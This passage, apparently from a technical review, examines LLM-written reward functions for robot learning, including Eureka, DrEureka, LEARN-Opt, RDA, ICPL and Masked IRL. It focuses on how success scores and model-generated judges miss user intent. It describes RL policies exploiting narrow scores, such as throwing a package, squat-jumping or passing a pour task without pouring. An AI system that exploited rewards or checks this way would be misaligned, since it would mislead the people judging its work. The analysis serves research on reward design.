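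### The general request and the designer's numbers

The clause for the running task combines a general request for steadiness, a statement that the policy will run in the real world, and a list of specific requirements. The ablation removed all three at once, so it can't show whether the words "steady" and "real world" led GPT-4 to think of the right reward terms or whether the designers' list had already supplied them.

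The printed rewards support the second explanation. Terms for smooth commands appear with and without the clause. The terms that appear only with it are for height, orientation and joint limits, all of which the clause names. The general words might still have influenced the weights, such as the 5 in the height factor, but the comparison doesn't show whether they did.

A better test would use four prompts: the bare instruction, the instruction with only the general words, the instruction with only the specific requirements, and the full version. Each would need several independent reward searches, because a single search may succeed by luck. If the general words alone regularly produced a term for height or tilt, that term would be coming from the model's common sense. If only the specific requirements did, the clause would be a convenient way for an expert to write a reward in English. That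 would still be useful, but not to someone who doesn't know how the robot should stand.

There appears to be no published test of this kind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026), the most systematic comparison of reward-writing methods so far, implements DrEureka and 13 other methods. It tests 30 design choices, but not the safety clause, and all its experiments are in simulation. The paper summarises the clause as an instruction "asking for stable, smooth motion", which leaves out the torso height and the joint limits, so a reader could easily attribute the clause's effect to the general request.

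Later systems have used generated rewards to train controllers for real robots without settling the question. In *AURA*, Zhu, Tanaka and Hong (2025) had language-model agents write rewards, physics ranges and training schedules for a humanoid 0.6 metres tall. In simulation, a version that started from a human-written reward did better at first than one that started without it. After five rounds, in which the system could draw on its records of earlier runs, the version without the human reward was ahead. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the expert's design may have steered the model towards a merely decent solution. An expert's numbers may therefore matter most when a system has no experience to learn from, as in DrEureka's first round. The tests on the real humanoid were only qualitative, so they can't confirm that the result holds outside the simulator.

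*HARBOR* (2026) gives agents even more of the work, including building the simulated environment and writing the training scripts. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports HARBOR's results on four real-robot tasks with ten trials each. Policies from three of the simulators succeeded in four to nine trials, and policies from a fourth succeeded in none to two. The policies from the fourth were already weak in simulation, mainly because the agents had trouble finding physics settings that gave stable control. Choosing the physics was therefore still a weak point two years after DrEureka. The comparison varies the simulator and not the prompt, so it doesn't test the effect of safety clauses.

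Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, show that a generated reward can transfer without a safety clause. Their robot hand had to keep hold of an object while rotating it. The task description covers repositioning the object and moving the fingers, but does not mention safety, smoothness or real hardware. Field and colleagues chose this description because simpler ones were unclear and very detailed ones introduced unwanted human biases, although they give no figures for the alternatives.

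On the real hand, policies trained with the best of three generated rewards made 1.37 rotations per attempt and held the object for 25.1 seconds, compared with 0.99 rotations and 20.0 seconds for a carefully tuned human reward. In simulation, the human reward produced the steadier grip. Field and colleagues suspect that its slow, cautious movements were a disadvantage on the real hand, where the faster policies detected a slipping object sooner and adjusted their grip.

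This result doesn't make the DrEureka clause unnecessary, because the hand's reward already discouraged the most obvious failure. The model could scale a penalty for ending an attempt early, which happens when the object strays too far. Experts had also designed the method for moving policies onto the real hand, and Field and colleagues left it unchanged. But the result is evidence against treating caution as a general rule for transfer. The running robot needed terms for height and tilt because a fast, low gait exploited the simulator, while the hand did better with faster movements than its human designers had favoured.

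## Why a success score does not restore the missing intent

Eureka and DrEureka use a fitness function to decide which generated rewards to keep. If the language model misreads the instruction, the search can drop the resulting reward only when the policies trained on it score badly. But someone has to write the fitness function too, and it usually leaves out most of what the instruction left out, so a reward that misses the intent can still score well. In DrEureka's comparison, the reward that produced the higher speed in simulation made the real robot fall on its face.

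### What the benchmark scores measure

Ma and colleagues list the instruction and fitness function for each of Eureka's 29 tasks in an appendix. Most of these functions are as narrow as the cabinet's position threshold or the humanoid's forward progress.

Some of the scores also omit things that the instruction does mention.

| What the description asks for | What the score checks | What else would pass |
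|---|---|---|
| Pour the water from a kettle into a bucket | The spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding the kettle at the bucket without pouring |
| Open a bottle with two hands so that the cap does not fall | The distance is above 0.03 | Dropping the cap on the floor |
| Push two blocks to their goals | Both blocks are within 0.1 of their goals | Pushing only the left block, for half marks (the right block alone earns nothing) |

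In the kettle task, Eureka revised a human-written reward and raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Both versions reward hands near the handles and a spout near the bucket. The task description includes pouring, but neither version has a term for tilting the kettle or for the water, so the 91% measures how often the spout reached the bucket.

This shortcut is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since most of the difficulty is in getting two robot hands to bring a kettle to a bucket. The shortcut matters more when the same score is used to judge which reward best captures what someone wanted.

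### What selection can repair

A success score works best when success is nearly all that anyone wants. In the grid games of Wang and colleagues, the agent has to reach a goal, and its route doesn't matter. Revising rewards using success rates gave 97.6% success on DoorKey, compared with 2.3% with no added reward. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 31.2% with the model's first attempt to 86.7% after revision.

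The system flags an agent for possibly exploiting its reward when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This rule gave false alarms on simulated running and hopping robots because those tasks have no point at which the robot has succeeded. An agent could run well, collect plenty of reward and still be flagged. Replacing the rule with one based on the trend in total reward removed this kind of false alarm but didn't reliably improve the running.

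A simple model shows what selection does to the qualities that a score leaves out. Suppose each candidate reward trains a policy with a measured quality, such as speed, and an unmeasured one, such as gentleness. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assume normal distributions, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The fastest of 16 policies will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for speed. Its expected gentleness is

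1.77 × ρ

If ρ is 0, the winner is as gentle as a typical candidate. If ρ is 0.3, selecting for speed improves gentleness by about half a standard deviation, and if ρ is −0.3, it reduces gentleness by the same amount.

Real tasks probably include both kinds of correlation. A humanoid that falls over stops covering ground, so selecting for progress also favours staying upright. But a robot often has to move more slowly to spare its motors. This fits the DrEureka paper's observation that Eureka's search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

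Following Eureka's advice to rescale or drop reward terms that hardly change could lead the model to delete a safety penalty that is working. In the humanoid run, GPT-4 discarded a term called "track_reward" because all its values were 0. But a collision penalty that stays at 0 might be broken, or the robot might never collide with anything, and the recorded values look the same in both cases.

Luck can also remove reward terms. During the search, Eureka trains only one policy on each candidate reward, so a carefully written reward that is slightly better on average can score lower than a carelessly written one that had a lucky training run.

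### The door tasks

In four of Eureka's tasks, a pair of robot hands has to open or close a door. The task descriptions seem to swap opening and closing.

| Task name | What the description asks for | Score needed to pass, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Handle distance below 0.5 |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Handle distance below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Handle distance above 0.5 |
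| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Handle distance below 0.5 |

The handle distance is presumably the gap between the handles of a double door, which is small when the door is shut. If so, the score in the first three rows matches the task's name and contradicts its description. In the last row, the score matches the description instead of the name, which could be a misprint in the appendix or a mistake in the task itself. If the task is really scored this way and the door starts closed, as the name implies, a robot that does nothing would pass.

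Selection can hide a faulty description like this. The description given to GPT-4 included the task's name, which contradicted the rest of the text, so GPT-4 might have written some rewards for each direction. Suppose the correct result is a closed door and only one reward in ten aims for it. The chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one such reward is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. That reward would then win the round, and the next batch would build on it. If the batch contained none, success would stay near zero, and Eureka would prompt the model to rewrite the whole reward.

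The search could therefore produce a reward that closes doors with a good success rate, without anyone noticing that the description mistakenly said "opened". The score measures only whether the door is open or shut, so it can correct this error but not a reward that slams the door. If the description were right and the score wrong, the same process would discard the rewards that followed the user's request.

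### Rewards that disagree with the expert's

Eureka's rewards often differ a lot from the experts' rewards but score higher. Ma and colleagues calculated both rewards for every step of a training run on a Eureka reward, then computed the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.30 for a cabinet reward and −0.26 for a reward for turning an object with a robot hand.

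The hand reward scored 1.45 and the cabinet reward 11.98 on the normalised scale, where the experts' rewards count as 1. The cabinet score is less impressive than it looks, because the scale divides by the gap between the expert's result and the result of training on the fitness function directly, and a small gap produces huge scores. Ma and colleagues capped scores at 3 when they averaged across tasks.

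On hard tasks, a generated reward can correlate weakly with an expert's and still score higher. One suggested explanation is that experts' rewards are further from ideal on these tasks, which leaves more room for better and unfamiliar designs. But an expert's reward may also include things the expert cared about that the fitness function ignores, such as gentle movement. A generated reward without those terms would also correlate weakly with the expert's and score higher. The fitness function can't distinguish these explanations, because it gives no credit for what the generated reward left out. Someone would have to watch the policies or measure something else, such as contact forces.

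A weak correlation is poor evidence of a different goal in any case. As Wang and colleagues explain, some additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. They have the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount on later reward, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to a situation. A large addition of this kind can make two rewards look unrelated at each step even though the same policy is best for both.

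The code for the hand reward suggests a less flattering explanation of its negative correlation. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. Let q be the sum of the products of the object's numbers with the target's. When the object is exactly in position, q is 1 or −1, and when it is half a turn away, q is 0. The reward's rotation factor is

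exp(−0.5 × min(q, 1 − q))

This factor equals 1 both when q is 1 and when q is 0, so an object half a turn away can earn as much from it as one in the right position. Its maximum, about 1.65, is at q = −1. According to a comment in the code, the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but this is false whenever q is negative.

The policy probably learned from the negative values of q, where the factor rises steadily as the object approaches the target. Either way, the hand turned the object often enough to beat the expert's reward. The reward scored well despite an apparent bug because the bug didn't stop the hand from succeeding. It is hard to see a new principle of reward design here.

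### Success and smoothness on a robot arm

A student project at Stanford measured success and smoothness separately for two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm slides an object to a target. GPT-4o's first reward for this task subtracted the remaining distance and a small penalty for large commands. It had no bonus for success, so a near miss earned almost as much as a hit.

Refining the reward in the style of Eureka raised success from 14% to 64%. The correlation between an attempt's total reward and its success rose from 0.28 to 0.87. By both measures this was a much better reward, but the rate of jerky commands also rose, from 8.8% to 14.3%. (The rate of overly large commands fell, from 15.6% to 11.9%.)

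The students also tried adding penalties for large commands, jerky commands and hazards such as dropping the object. On the sliding task, success was 62%, with large commands down to 2.9% and jerky ones to 4.8%. On a task where the arm picks up and moves an object, success fell from 52% to 3%. Jerky commands nearly disappeared, but large commands rose from 15.5% to 59.2%, so the penalties did not reliably produce restraint, even where they sharply reduced success.

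The correlation between reward and success for that failed version was 0.99. The few successful attempts earned more reward, but the arm had hardly learned to succeed. So a reward can rank finished attempts almost perfectly and still be useless for training. The project was small, with 100 test attempts per policy, and it measured commands instead of forces or collisions, so it is better evidence that success and smoothness can occur separately than of how often they do.

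### A score written from the same text

If the benchmark's score is too narrow, a person can judge the behaviour instead, or a language model can write a new score. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, took the second approach. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and a short objective, but no fitness function and no simulator code. It works as follows:

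1. A language model lists what the robot can observe and control, then writes eight candidate rewards.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records the raw numbers from test runs.
3. A model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. Another prompt turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the candidates.
4. The system repeats the third step until it has three of these "analysers", which vote on the best candidate.
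5. The winning reward and its scores go back to the model, which writes new variations. The same three analysers judge every later round.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five of Eureka's tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. They ran the full search ten times per task, then trained new policies on each final reward using random seeds that the search had not used. The best of the ten rewards beat the simulator's original reward on every task except the humanoid. On the cabinet task, policies trained on it kept the drawer open for 52% of the test steps, compared with 36% for the original reward and 26% for Eureka's best, although these figures varied a lot between seeds.

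The average LEARN-Opt search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, and so did the average Eureka search. Someone using LEARN-Opt therefore needs to run it several times and pick the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best result with metrics they had written themselves. A user without such a metric would have ten rewards and no equally good way to choose between them.

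Replacing the generated metrics in LEARN-Opt with human ones also helped. On the ant task, the average speed over ten searches rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The best result was slightly slower, so the main benefit was fewer bad searches.

The generated metrics depended on human help as well. The objective was just "Open the cabinet door", but the description of the robot and cabinet stated that the drawer counts as open when its position exceeds 0.35. People had put that description together from existing documentation and the simulator's source code. The model did not have to work out how far open is open enough, because the threshold had moved from the fitness function into the text. (Eureka's threshold for the same task was 0.39, which gives some idea of how arbitrary these numbers are.)

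### A model that watches the robot

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), which Lee and colleagues published in 2026, judges videos instead of calculating a metric. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks. RDA then trains a policy on each candidate reward and shows GPT-5 images and reward values from three runs. GPT-5 marks each subtask as failed (0), partly done (0.5) or done (1) and explains why. RDA selects the reward with the highest average mark. GPT-5 then rewrites any subtask whose wording let the robot misbehave, and revises the reward code to match.

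One task has a humanoid push a package to a target. The benchmark counts the task as done when the package is within 0.1 m of the target, however it got there. Eureka's humanoid threw the package, and an early RDA policy leaned on it with its torso. Both passed. GPT-5 detected that the RDA humanoid's hands were barely touching the package and changed the subtask to require both palms on its rear face. In the new code, it multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with one hand or with the torso earned almost nothing for forward motion.

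Lee and colleagues measured how well the behaviour matched the instruction by having GPT-4.1 rate videos of the final policies.

| | Match with the instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks, RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly higher than RDA |
| 4 humanoid tasks, RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task alone, RDA's policy was already reaching the target every time when its match with the instruction was only 0.30. Further rounds raised the match to 0.68, while Eureka's stood at 0.28. (Lee and colleagues write that they divided ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, but they also report a 0.08 for the human-written reward, which that method can't produce. The exact scale is therefore unclear.)

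Most of the gain came from analyzing video of the robot. In tests on the package task and a charger-plugging task, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised the average match from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then added only 0.02, though it raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. The whole process is compute-intensive, taking 240 to 360 GPU hours for each humanoid task.

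RDA clearly improves on a success score that ignores part of the instruction. But the package instruction, which Lee and colleagues wrote themselves, was much more detailed than Eureka's one-line requests. It specified both hands behind the box, firm contact and smooth movement. Eureka received the same text in this experiment, but its success score let it ignore most of those details. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model watching videos can enforce the requirements stated in an instruction, but much weaker evidence about those the instruction leaves out.

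RDA does have one way to catch violations of unstated requirements. Its prompt tells GPT-5 to look for "unnatural or unintended behavior", with crawling as an example. This could catch a humanoid that crawls to the package even if nobody mentioned walking upright. But GPT-5 judges what is unnatural by its own default assumptions, which the user may not share.

### One misreading in both the reward and the test

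A fitness function that a person writes is incomplete, but it is partly independent of the instruction because its author may know things that aren't in the text. A score that a model derives from the same text lacks this independence, so, like generated reward code, it adds no evidence about the user's intent. It can still help test whether a reward trains the behaviour that the model inferred from the text. Videos help with that too, since they show what the robot did, but they don't show what the user wanted.

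Suppose a user in one of the door tasks wants a door closed but pastes in a description that mistakenly asks for it to be opened. LEARN-Opt's model would write rewards for opening the door, its analysers would measure how far the door opened, and their votes would select the policy that opened it furthest. RDA would make "open the door" a subtask and give full marks to a video of an open door. GPT-4.1's judgement would match, because it would be based on the same sentence. A human-written score that checked whether the door was closed would stay at zero, which would lead someone to investigate.

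Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. If three analysers each misread the task 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority misreads it only

3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. But LEARN-Opt's analysers come from the same model, the same text and a setting that keeps its answers fairly uniform. If they always make the same mistake together, the figure stays at 20%. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate the videos because GPT-5 might favour its own work. That reduces one kind of bias, but a fault in the instruction would mislead both models.

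It therefore helps to keep two scores that come from different sources. RDA's prompts include the benchmark's own success condition, which might expose a swapped door description. In the package task, a perfect success rate alongside a match of 0.30 was a clear sign that something was wrong. But a user who has only a one-sentence description of a new task has no second score to compare.

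## Recovering the intent through feedback, demonstrations and questions

Without a second score, the best remaining source of information about an instruction is the person who wrote it. Text2Reward collects feedback from that person after every round of training. Xie and colleagues expect some instructions to leave out a preference, as when a user says "open the cabinet" without mentioning the handle. They expect others to leave out a plan. "Clean up the desk" may be too hard to learn, whereas a request to pick up the items and put them in the drawer gives the robot intermediate goals.

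Text2Reward handles both by showing the user a video of the trained policy, adding the user's comments to the next prompt, and having GPT-4 revise the reward. In the cabinet case, the comment "use the door handles" would be enough.

Xie and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot with the instruction "control the Ant to lie down". The ant lay down the wrong way up. The user replied that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and after GPT-4 rewrote the reward, a newly trained ant lay the way the user wanted. Taken literally, the correction contradicts itself, because a torso with its top facing down has its bottom facing up. It probably worked because there were only two options, so rejecting one was enough to identify the other. GPT-4 had little trouble with "lie down" itself, as Xie and colleagues judged that the ant lay down in 98 of 100 runs in tests without feedback.

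Xie and colleagues also used comments to fix the reward for a failing task, in which a robot arm stacks one cube on another. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt included an example reward from another task, but helped less without the example. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, though they looked only at the videos and learning curves. The result is therefore better evidence that comments can repair a reward than that ordinary users would write good comments.

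### Five rounds with a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues print a complete exchange in which a person comments on the rewards GPT-4 writes for Eureka's humanoid, which had to run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and the person's comment replaced the automatic summary.

| Round | What GPT-4 put into the reward | What the person complained about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, with penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | The robot moves in forward squat jumps |
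| 2 | New terms for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground | A "duck walk": the legs alternate, but the torso is very low |
| 3 | Twice the weight on an upright torso, a reward for torso height, and a penalty for a low torso | The robot hops on one foot |
| 4 | New penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation | The penalty for a low torso has gone |
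| 5 | The penalty for a low torso, restored | |

After each of the first two complaints, the robot learned a gait that avoided the old fault but had a new one. The person had presumably wanted an upright, two-legged run from the start, but had no reason to mention hopping before seeing the robot do it.

The fourth complaint, unlike the earlier ones, is about the reward and not the robot. GPT-4 had dropped an earlier fix while adding new terms. The person could have noticed this in the code or in the plain-English summary below it, which no longer mentioned a low torso. Someone who saw only videos would have noticed only when the duck walk came back. GPT-4 had also dropped the reward for torso height in round four. The person didn't mention this, and that reward is still missing from the round-five code.

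Some of the new terms don't measure what their names suggest. The term for alternating legs is the difference between two joint positions at a single instant, so a robot that always holds the same pose can score as well as one that alternates. The penalty for having both feet off the ground sums over all simulated copies of the robot and subtracts the same total from each, so it can't single out the ones that jump. That may have been lucky, because running, unlike walking, has moments when both feet are in the air. The person still reported alternating legs after round two, but with only one reward per round, some of the changes in gait may have come from chance in the training and not from the new terms.

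Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the best humanoid from the standard version of Eureka. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran a bit slower and the instruction had asked for maximum speed. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, but they asked the students which video they preferred and did not measure falls or strain on the joints. They also compared only two robots, so the result can't show how often such a dialogue leads to a better robot.

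The dialogue at least took little computation. It needed five rewards and four short comments, compared with up to 400 rewards for a full Eureka search.

### Choosing between videos

A person can also give feedback without explaining anything. In the usual form of preference-based learning, people compare pairs of video clips, and a neural network learns a reward that agrees with their choices. The network starts with no knowledge of the task, so even a reward for pressing a button can take more than 10,000 comparisons. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, replace the network with a language model that already knows roughly what running or jumping involves. In-Context Preference Learning, as they call the method, works like this:

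1. GPT-4 writes six working reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each.
2. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst.
3. GPT-4 receives the code of the best and worst rewards, the values of their terms during training, and a description of how the winning reward has changed between rounds. It then writes six new rewards.
4. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

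Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds and the final choice therefore take 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

In the main experiment, the benchmark's own score took the person's place and always chose correctly. These are the results on three of the nine tasks (higher is better):

| | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand turning an object |
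|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 rewards, no comparisons | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL, 49 comparisons | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |
| Eureka, given the score itself | 10.86 | 9.06 | 11.53 |

Yu, Tan and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the older methods. In the second row, the best of GPT-4's rewards, written with no feedback, already beat the older methods on these tasks, so much of the saving comes from GPT-4's prior training.

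The gain from the preferences themselves is smaller. On five tasks, simulated preferences improved the score by an average of 27% over the rewards written without feedback, and real volunteers improved it by about 18%. More than half of the volunteers' gain came from one task, with a simulated drone. Without that task, their average gain was about 9%, and their gain on the humanoid task was 1%. The scores also varied a lot between runs.

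Those five tasks have a known score, so they test whether a person can take the place of that score. Another task, to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", comes closer to an unwritten intent. An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), describes the most common result as a "leg-lift jump". The robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. Because the robot leaves the ground, this would count as a jump under a simple score.

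The volunteer rejected this jump in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. Twenty other people compared the result with the best video from rewards written without feedback, and 17 preferred the ICPL version. As with Eureka, this was a vote on one pair of videos. The volunteer's first choice is still informative, because that robot would have been discarded as a failure if it had been scored on leaving the ground.

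Volunteers pick the best and worst of six videos without giving a reason. Each round has 6 × 5 = 30 possible answers, or just under 5 bits of information. If the best robot is faster, smoother and more upright than the worst, GPT-4 has to guess from the two pieces of code which of these differences mattered. A comment such as "the torso is very low" identifies the problem directly, and the researchers suggest adding written explanations to ICPL. Their volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while the new policies trained.

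### A demonstration and the shortest path

Showing a robot what to do is sometimes easier than describing it. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from a person's demonstrations, but many rewards fit the same demonstration. Someone who guides a robot arm along a curve may be steering it away from a laptop, keeping it close to a person, or both.

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, combines a demonstration with a short command, so that each can clear up the other. The arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, as described earlier. When the command is incomplete, the method goes through these steps:

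1. A person demonstrates a path and gives a command such as "Stay away".
2. A program works out the shortest path between the same start and end points.
3. GPT-5 receives both paths as lists of positions and completes the command so that it explains the difference between them. If the person's path moved away from the table, the result can be "Stay away from the table".
4. GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the completed command.
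5. A neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations, with a penalty for reacting to any of the other numbers.

Someone with no special wishes would take the shortest path. A detour takes extra effort, so the person probably has a reason for it, and the command narrows down what that reason could be. Inverse reward design makes the same kind of inference from a written reward instead of a path.

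The penalty in the last step is

λ × Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the situation s with random noise added to number j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If GPT-4o labels the laptop irrelevant, training penalizes the network whenever moving the laptop changes the reward. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers, but this made GPT-4o's mistakes much more harmful.

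GPT-5 completed the command correctly 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about 42% of the time, since the missing part was either one of three objects or one of two relations ("close" or "away"). GPT-4o's picks were right 71% of the time with the completed commands, up from the 53% reported earlier for incomplete ones.

On preferences that were new to the system, the reward learned by Masked IRL identified the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a standard method trained on the incomplete commands. When the commands were clear, the standard method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Masked IRL also did better on a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The paths it chose fell short of the best available path by 45% less than those the standard method chose.

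The tests with incomplete commands were fairly easy because they involved only one preference at a time and three possible objects. The comparison also can't show whether a person cares about the laptop when the shortest path already runs well clear of it, because even someone who cares has no need for a detour.

### A separate place for preferences

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian and colleagues start from preferences that the user has already put into words. GPT-4o turns these preferences into rewards, which are added to the task's own reward during training. In one test, an agent in a simulated home moves apples and eggs from a table to the sink. The user wants it to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

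An ordinary reward function can't express the first wish here, because it sees only the current situation and action, and neither records what the agent delivered last. The method therefore divides the job into subtasks and uses two sums:

- for choosing a subtask: task reward + preference(previous subtask, situation, next subtask)
- for carrying it out: progress reward + preference(situation, current subtask, action)

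GPT-4o writes only the two preference terms. It is given the rough size of the task reward but not its code. Unlike Eureka, the method has no access to a fitness function while it generates rewards. It discards candidates whose code is invalid or whose policies fail the task, and returns all the rest.

Among the policies that completed their task, these shares met the preferences as fully as possible:

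| | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Chopping salad in a set order | 10% | 93% |

Stating a preference can backfire, as it did with avoiding the stool. On a hand-written measure of stool avoidance, where 0 is perfect, agents averaged −23.4 with no preference reward and −35.2 with an ordinary generated reward. The generated reward penalised closeness to the stool only at the instant the agent picked something up or put it down, not on the way there. With the two-level reward, agents averaged −3.8.

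Thirty people also rated videos from 1 to 5 for how well the agents followed the written preferences. The two-level version scored 4.47 for chopping order, compared with 1.70 for the ordinary one. The ratings were similar for keeping out of danger zones while carrying supplies, because the ordinary reward could already check whether the agent was carrying something. The participants judged the agents against the same text GPT-4o had received, so the study provides little evidence about wishes that the user never wrote down.

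### Questions before and during training

A question takes the user seconds to answer, whereas a round of training can take hours, so it makes sense to ask before training, though few reward-writing systems do. An earlier paper on the underwater-robot method ERFSL, *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a modest version of this step. Before any reward code exists, a language model looks for possible problems in the task description and suggests improvements, which a person can then make.

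*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a more active way to find out what a user means by words such as "respectful". GPT-4 Turbo guesses which features of an agent's behaviour the user is basing decisions on, and lists others the user could consider. A language model then labels example runs as respectful or not. The system asks the user about the runs with the most uncertain labels and adds the user's explanations to the model's prompt.

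Questions can also help people work out what they want. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in a new situation often have no settled preference and form one by thinking about trade-offs, so the paper's system guides them through a dialogue. A question about fragile objects might help the owner of the vase, because it could remind them of the vase before the robot breaks it.

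The hard part is knowing what to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in a person's demonstrations. They model the probability of a demonstrated path as

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

where φᵢ is a measurable feature such as the distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path. A person who doesn't care about the laptop and a person who was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it can therefore produce the same demonstrations. This is the earlier problem of the unmentioned vase again, with movements instead of words.

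Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares this variation with what simulated robots produce when they either pursue the feature or ignore it. If the person seems to have neglected the distance to a laptop, for example, the robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a real arm, people who received such explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who had no guidance or only watched the robot.

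Someone who struggled to give the first demonstrations will find new ones hard too. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two paths that differ in the neglected feature, says which feature to look at, and asks which path the person prefers. In simulations with few questions, starting with better-aimed beliefs about what the person wanted improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference questions. In a study with people, both the better-aimed questions and the explanations helped, and each made the other more effective.

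Both methods need a list of candidate features and use a language model to judge which are relevant. In the second method, the robot starts out nearly certain that the person doesn't care about features the model labels irrelevant. If the model labels the vase irrelevant, the robot will probably never ask about it. The questions therefore depend on some of the same default readings they are supposed to check.

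Other questions can wait until the robot is working. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains an agent to fetch objects and to ask questions like "Is it the red cup?" when there are four cups on the table. The answer changes where the agent goes, without any retraining. A question about gait has to come before training, because a policy trained to hop can't switch to running when someone objects.

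No study seems to have directly compared asking first with correcting afterwards on the same robot task. The poor results mentioned earlier for models that question a simulated user suggest that a model shouldn't decide alone when it has asked enough.

### What each method costs and misses

The methods ask for different kinds of effort, and each one leaves out something different.

| Method | What the person provides | Main cost | What it can miss |
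|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on videos (Text2Reward, Eureka) | A few sentences | A round of training for each comment | Faults that the video doesn't show |
| Best and worst videos (ICPL) | 49 comparisons | 30 trained policies, with hours of waiting between rounds | The same faults, and the reasons for each choice |
| Demonstrations with a command (Masked IRL) | About five to ten demonstrations per preference | Guiding the robot by hand | Wishes that the shortest path already meets |
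| Written preferences (Hierarchical Reward Design) | A sentence or two | Little effort, but a task reward must already exist | Anything the person didn't think to write |
| Questions about neglected features | Answers, after some demonstrations | A list of features to ask about | Features that are not on the list, or that the model considers irrelevant |

Comments are probably most worth collecting for faults that anyone can see. Anyone watching one video would have quickly rejected the DrEureka policy that dragged the robot's hip along the ground. Few people could tell from a video whether the motors were overheating, or how hard a gripper was pulling on a cabinet handle. In a milder case, Yu, Tan and colleagues left a four-legged robot out of their human trials because viewers couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following its speed commands.

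Rare faults are easy to miss too. If a robot drops an object in one run out of 50, someone who watches five runs has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of seeing a drop. They would need to watch about 150 runs for a 95% chance, which few people would do even once, let alone after every round of training.

More videos don't help with situations that the simulator never produces. Mindermann and colleagues note the same problem with human designers, who adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right and so guarantee good behaviour only in the training environment. In their method, the designer makes a series of choices between reward functions, selected to reveal the most about the true reward. This method did much better than ordinary inverse reward design in new environments. However, the designer has to know what each reward would lead to. Most users can't work that out from code, and if the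 humanoid's simulated track has no people on it, no video will show them how the humanoid runs near a person.

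## Whether the model's commonsense closes the gap or hides it

If no score, video or comment covers a requirement, a robot will meet it only by luck or because the language model included it in the reward. In Eureka, for example, GPT-4 rewarded a running humanoid for keeping its torso up, though nobody had asked for that. But additions like this can also make a reward look more complete than it is.

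### Two outcomes and how to tell them apart

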